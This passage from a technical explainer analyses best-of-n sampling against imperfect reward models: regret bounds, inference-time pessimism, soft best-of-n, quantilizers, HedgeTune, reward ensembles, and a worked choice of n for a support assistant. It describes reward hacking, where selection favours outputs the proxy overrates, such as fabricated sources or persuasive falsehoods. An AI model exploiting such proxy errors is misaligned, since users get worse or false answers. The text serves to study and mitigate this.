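No method can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. The proxy could be exact on 99% of base outputs and wrong by 0.1 on the other 1%. If the best outputs are in that 1%, no amount of sampling will show which of them the proxy scores wrongly.

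For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove the following bound, up to a constant factor:

regret ≲ R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the better policy's. The second term comes from the cap of n on the density ratio. Because of this cap, selection can raise the mean squared error from ε² to at most nε², and the average error is at most the square root of that, √n·ε.

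With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two terms balance at about 1,300 samples, where each is about 0.36. The limit for any method, ε√C, is 0.1. The relative gap widens as the proxy improves, because the best guarantee for best-of-n shrinks like ε^(2/3) while the limit shrinks like ε. A better proof could not close the gap, because Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n does lose this much.

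Best-of-n does much better if the maximum of the better policy's density ratio, C∞, is not much larger than the ratio's average. It then needs only about C∞·log(R/ε) samples and comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit. This condition holds for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. If 5% of base answers are correct, the ideal policy makes each of them 20 times as likely, so the average and the maximum are both 20.

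### Inference-time pessimism

Best-of-n uses one number, n, to set both the amount of searching and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues propose a rule called inference-time pessimism, which separates them. It works as follows:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, score − c)/β over the batch equals 1. The developer chooses β.
3. Give each output the weight max(0, score − c)/β, which is the density ratio it should end up with.
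4. Go through a fresh set of N outputs, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one extra draw.

In the ten-answer example with β = 1, the cutoff is 6. Answers 7, 8, 9 and 10 get weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the rule returns them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. Answer 10 is the one with the invented source. The average true reward is 5.0, whereas with best-of-n it falls to 1.1 at n = 20. With this rule, more samples only bring the results closer to these percentages.

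The weights maximize the average proxy reward minus β times the χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 for the new policy. This penalty grows much faster than the KL divergence when a few outputs become far more common. With the best β and any sufficiently large N, the regret is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the limit. True quality can still fall as N grows, but not below the level this bound guarantees. The best β depends on C and ε, which the developer usually doesn't know.

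Huang and colleagues tested both rules on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using 20,000 answers per prompt. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, with pessimism first and best-of-8,192 second.

| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
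| MMLU, math and chemistry | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, but many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored pessimism, because the researchers used the best β they found but kept n at 8,192. A developer who had chosen an n near best-of-n's peak might have seen no difference. Huang and colleagues point out that answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case.

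### Best-of-n judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block measure regret in win rate under the true reward instead of average true reward. They measure proxy error with ε_pw, the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random base outputs is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. They measure the distance to the better policy with the E_M-divergence described earlier, where M is the cap on the density ratio.

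Their bound for best-of-n, again up to a constant factor, is

regret ≲ n·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/ε_pw)

They also prove that every method has regret of at least about M·ε_pw + E_M in some case, even with the best M. This proof assumes that no single output has a positive probability, which is a good approximation for long answers. Tuned best-of-n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and it also needs close to the smallest possible number of samples.

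Best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant: draw N outputs, then return one of the best N/M at random. This is the batch version of a quantilizer described earlier, with q = 1/M. Its regret is at most a constant times

E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N

Drawing more samples can only improve this bound. Sriraman and Block's claim that the variant eliminates reward hacking is true only with respect to N. The error term still grows with M, so a developer who sets M too high will select for the proxy's mistakes no matter how large N is.

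The result also covers comparisons with a different opponent, such as the stronger model on a public leaderboard. The error term then grows by a factor of L, the opponent's largest density ratio relative to the base distribution. L could be very large if the opponent often writes answers that the base model almost never would.

### Why the verdicts differ

The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different losses. In the cases Huang and colleagues construct, best-of-n loses a lot of reward on a small set of outputs. Win rate barely changes in such cases, because a method that returns a disastrous answer 1% of the time loses at most one percentage point of win rate, however bad the answer is.

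The assumptions about the proxy also differ, and neither implies the other. Doubling every score of a perfect proxy leaves ε_pw at zero but can make ε large. A proxy with tiny numerical errors can still misrank many pairs if most outputs are almost equally good. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ε_pw gives no general guarantee about average true reward.

Win rate seems the better measure for tasks such as creative writing. Average true reward, or a direct limit on harm, is better where a few answers could cause most of the harm. When answers are simply right or wrong, win rate and average true reward agree, and so do the papers' conclusions.

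A developer can't use either bound to choose n for a typical system. For the error term in the win-rate bound to stay near 0.1 at n = 64, ignoring the constant, the proxy would have to misrank fewer than about one pair in 5,000. Reward models for open-ended writing are far less accurate than that, yet WebGPT's judges clearly preferred best-of-64 to single answers. The bounds describe the worst possible arrangement of errors, so the developer needs to measure how the errors are actually arranged.

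### Soft best-of-n

A gentler rule is to favor high scores without always taking the highest. In soft best-of-n, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues analyzed in 2025, the developer draws n outputs and returns output i with probability

e^(λ·r_i) / Σ e^(λ·r_j)

where r_i is its score. With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three draws score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, the rule returns them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time.

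For a fixed λ, drawing more samples brings the output distribution closer to the tilted distribution, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The pressure therefore levels off instead of growing with log n. The density ratio is still at most n. Unlike best-of-n, the rule depends on the reward model's units. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues have since studied the rule's regret when the proxy is imperfect.

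Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, another way to approximate the tilted distribution, with μ as its only setting. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. For scores uniform between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average proxy reward. The rule uses μ + 1 samples on average, and no output becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely.

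### Stopping before the peak

Khalaf and colleagues also give a procedure for tuning these rules, called HedgeTune. The developer collects outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to quantiles, and finds the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-n, with Q(u) as the average true reward at quantile u, this is the n that solves

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

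The factor 1 + n·log u is positive only above the quantile e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n of the ranking, or the top 1% at n = 100. Increasing n moves probability from outputs below that quantile to outputs above it, which helps as long as the outputs above have a better average under the formula's weights. For soft best-of-n, the developer stops raising λ once higher proxy scores no longer go with higher true rewards among the selected outputs.

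A solution to the equation is not always the best n, because the curve can have more than one turning point. The June 2025 version of Khalaf and colleagues' paper states that it has at most one for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 in the bottom half of the ranking and between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is 0.51 at n = 1, falls to 0.10 at n = 10, rises to 0.90 at n = 1,000 and then falls toward zero. The curve is guaranteed to have at most one turning point if the true reward itself has at most one across the ranking. Otherwise, the developer should look at the whole curve.

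Khalaf and colleagues first tested the procedure on 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt, with a proxy that they had reversed at the top of its range. When they reversed the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ averaged about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50 onward.

They then repeated the gold-model experiment on a small scale, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia base model and 44-million-parameter proxies. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or λ kept it at its peak. Selecting with some proxies gave worse answers from the start, and the best λ was then zero, which means not selecting at all.

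### How the rules handle the same flaw

The best rule depends on where the proxy's errors are. Suppose each output's true reward equals its proxy quantile, except that the top 1% are worthless. The table shows the best each rule can do. The first, second and fourth rows assume enough samples that chance variation between batches doesn't matter.

| Rule | Best setting | Chance of a worthless output | Average true reward |
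|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q ≈ 0.14 | 7% | 0.859 |
| Inference-time pessimism | β ≈ 0.029 | 8% | 0.839 |
| Best-of-n | n = 9 | 9% | 0.814 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ ≈ 10.5 | 10% | 0.806 |

The quantilizer does best because it treats everything in the top 14% alike, while the other rules give extra weight to the very top, where the flaw is. If the top 1% were exceptionally good instead, treating the top 14% alike would be a disadvantage. Soft best-of-n does slightly worse than ordinary best-of-n here, so it doesn't help with every kind of error, but extra samples do it little harm. With 1,000 samples, best-of-n almost always returns a worthless output, while the other three rules stay close to the values in the table.

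### Adjusting the rule to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that no single rule suits every prompt. Its method chooses between exponential weights, as in soft best-of-n, and gentler linear weights that resemble pessimism, based on how many of a prompt's scores are close to the maximum.

They scale scores from 0 to 1 and use the Hill estimator to estimate a number κ from the highest √N scores in the batch. In their model, the share of outputs scoring above 0.9 is 1% when κ is 0.5, 10% when κ is 1, and 32% when κ is 2. They call a large κ a heavy tail, although that term usually means that a few scores lie far above the rest.

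The method then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and samples each candidate in proportion to [1 + (α−1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1)). As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear. With λ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weights, 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2. Even the linear end differs from the rule of Huang and colleagues, because it never drops a low-scoring candidate completely.

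Hsu and colleagues tested three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, using four reward models and up to 1,024 samples per prompt. They also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on general instructions, with a larger reward model as the judge. In their plots, true reward eventually fell as N grew under best-of-n and soft best-of-n, while it leveled off early under pessimism. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than pessimism and did not decline afterward. They acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

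Even with better estimates, the distribution of proxy scores cannot show which high scores are mistakes, so a developer still needs true scores to set λ and to check that the method helps. In the main experiments, κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, so half the prompts get an α above 1.5 regardless of how good the reward model is.

### Tempering and reward ensembles

Combining several reward models is an older defense. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles help reduce overoptimization. Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the models can make similar errors. If every model gives long answers higher scores, averaging the scores or taking the lowest will still favor length.

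Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each model's evidence is normally distributed and each model picks the right one of two answers 84% of the time. Ten models with independent errors would be right 99.9% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models would be right 91% of the time, and adding more models could not raise that above 92%.

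Their method combines an ensemble with tempering, which changes how much the base model's own probabilities count. Each candidate's score is

(α − 1)·log p(y) + Σ w_i·s_i(y)

where p(y) is its base probability and the s_i are the scores from the other models. With α above 1, the rule favors answers that the base model considers likely, which guards against rare outputs that a reward model overrates. The weights come from calibration: the developer takes a few hundred prompts with known true scores and adjusts α and the w_i by gradient ascent until the average true reward stops improving. The rule then samples a candidate as soft best-of-n does, or takes the one with the highest combined score.

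To see how this handles a bad proxy, Wang and colleagues paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. They used 200 multiple-choice science questions from ScienceQA for calibration and 4,041 for testing. LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it gave its most likely answer. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, calibration gave it a negative weight, so a higher proxy score counted against an answer.

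They also tested an ensemble of four small language models on GSM8K. These were generative models, not trained reward models, and each scored an answer by the average log-probability per token it gave that answer. The table shows the accuracy of selecting the answer with the highest combined score, averaged over batches of 20 to 200 samples.

| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Equal weights | Best-of-n, best single or summed score | Calibrated weights |
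|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration added 1 to 3 percentage points over the best uncalibrated score for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest, Phi-3.5-mini. Most of the weaker models' gain came from selection itself, not calibration. A single answer from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than the other three models were with up to 200 samples, so a developer with access to it would gain more by changing the base model than by changing the selection rule.

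### A worked choice of n

A developer who wants to use best-of-n in a customer-support assistant faces three limits. True quality should not be past its peak, harmful answers should stay rare, and the sampling has to fit the budget.

To find the peak, the developer draws 1,000 answers to each of several hundred test prompts, scores them with the proxy, and has people rate those with the most weight in the best-of-n estimates. The fitted curve peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples. Because the curve is nearly flat there, refitting it to random subsets of the prompts gives peaks from 80 to 300 samples. The developer sets the limit at 80 because stopping there loses less than 1% of the maximum gain if the peak is at 150.

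For harm, the developer checks 30,000 base answers for dangerous instructions, such as telling a customer to open a sealed battery, and finds none. This gives 95% confidence that the base rate p is below 1 in 10,000. The company will tolerate at most one such answer in 500. Since best-of-n returns harmful answers at a rate of at most np, n can be at most 20.

Generating and scoring an answer costs $0.0025, and the company will spend $0.16 per question, which pays for 64.

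| Limit | Basis | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | Lower end of the range for the peak | 80 |
| Rare harm | Tolerated rate of 1 in 500, base rate below 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| Budget | $0.16 per question at $0.0025 per sample | 64 |

The developer uses n = 20, the smallest of the limits. On the fitted curve, n = 20 keeps 92% of the maximum gain, and n = 64 would keep 99%. But to use n = 64 under the same harm limit, the developer would have to show that the base rate is below about 1 in 32,000, which takes 96,000 harmless samples. The extra 7 percentage points may not be worth that much testing.

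Testing the selected answers directly requires fewer human judgments. If 1,500 answers chosen by best-of-64 include no harmful ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers after selection is below 1 in 500. Generating them takes the same 96,000 samples, but people have to check only the 1,500 winners. However, the result applies only to that reward model and that n. The limit from np still holds if the developer replaces the reward model, as long as the base distribution stays the same.

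The developer could also use the whole budget and stay within the harm limit by drawing 64 answers and returning one of the best four at random. This makes harmful answers at most 16 times as common. The proxy win rate is 96.2%, compared with 95.2% for best-of-20. To check whether customers would notice the difference, the developer can apply the new rule to the answers that people have already rated.

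### Failures these limits would miss

A flaw that the proxy shares with the people or models supplying the true scores would not appear in any of these numbers. Suppose 2% of base answers contain a persuasive fabrication that both the reward model and the raters prefer to an honest answer. Best-of-20 would return one up to 33% of the time, and this would appear as an improvement on the measured curve. If the same raters also counted harmful answers, they would miss these fabrications. A better test is to give specialists time to fact-check a few hundred selected answers and compare them with ordinary answers from the base model.

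Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. If one customer in 1,000 asks a type of question that the base model answers harmfully 5% of the time, those answers add only 1 in 20,000 to the overall rate of harmful answers, which is within the measured limit. But best-of-20 could give a harmful answer to as many as 64% of those customers. The developer should test high-risk questions separately and either set a lower n for them or turn selection off for them.

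The limit on n also applies to only one round of selection. Training the model on selected answers compounds the selection, so the developer has to measure the base rate again after each round of training.
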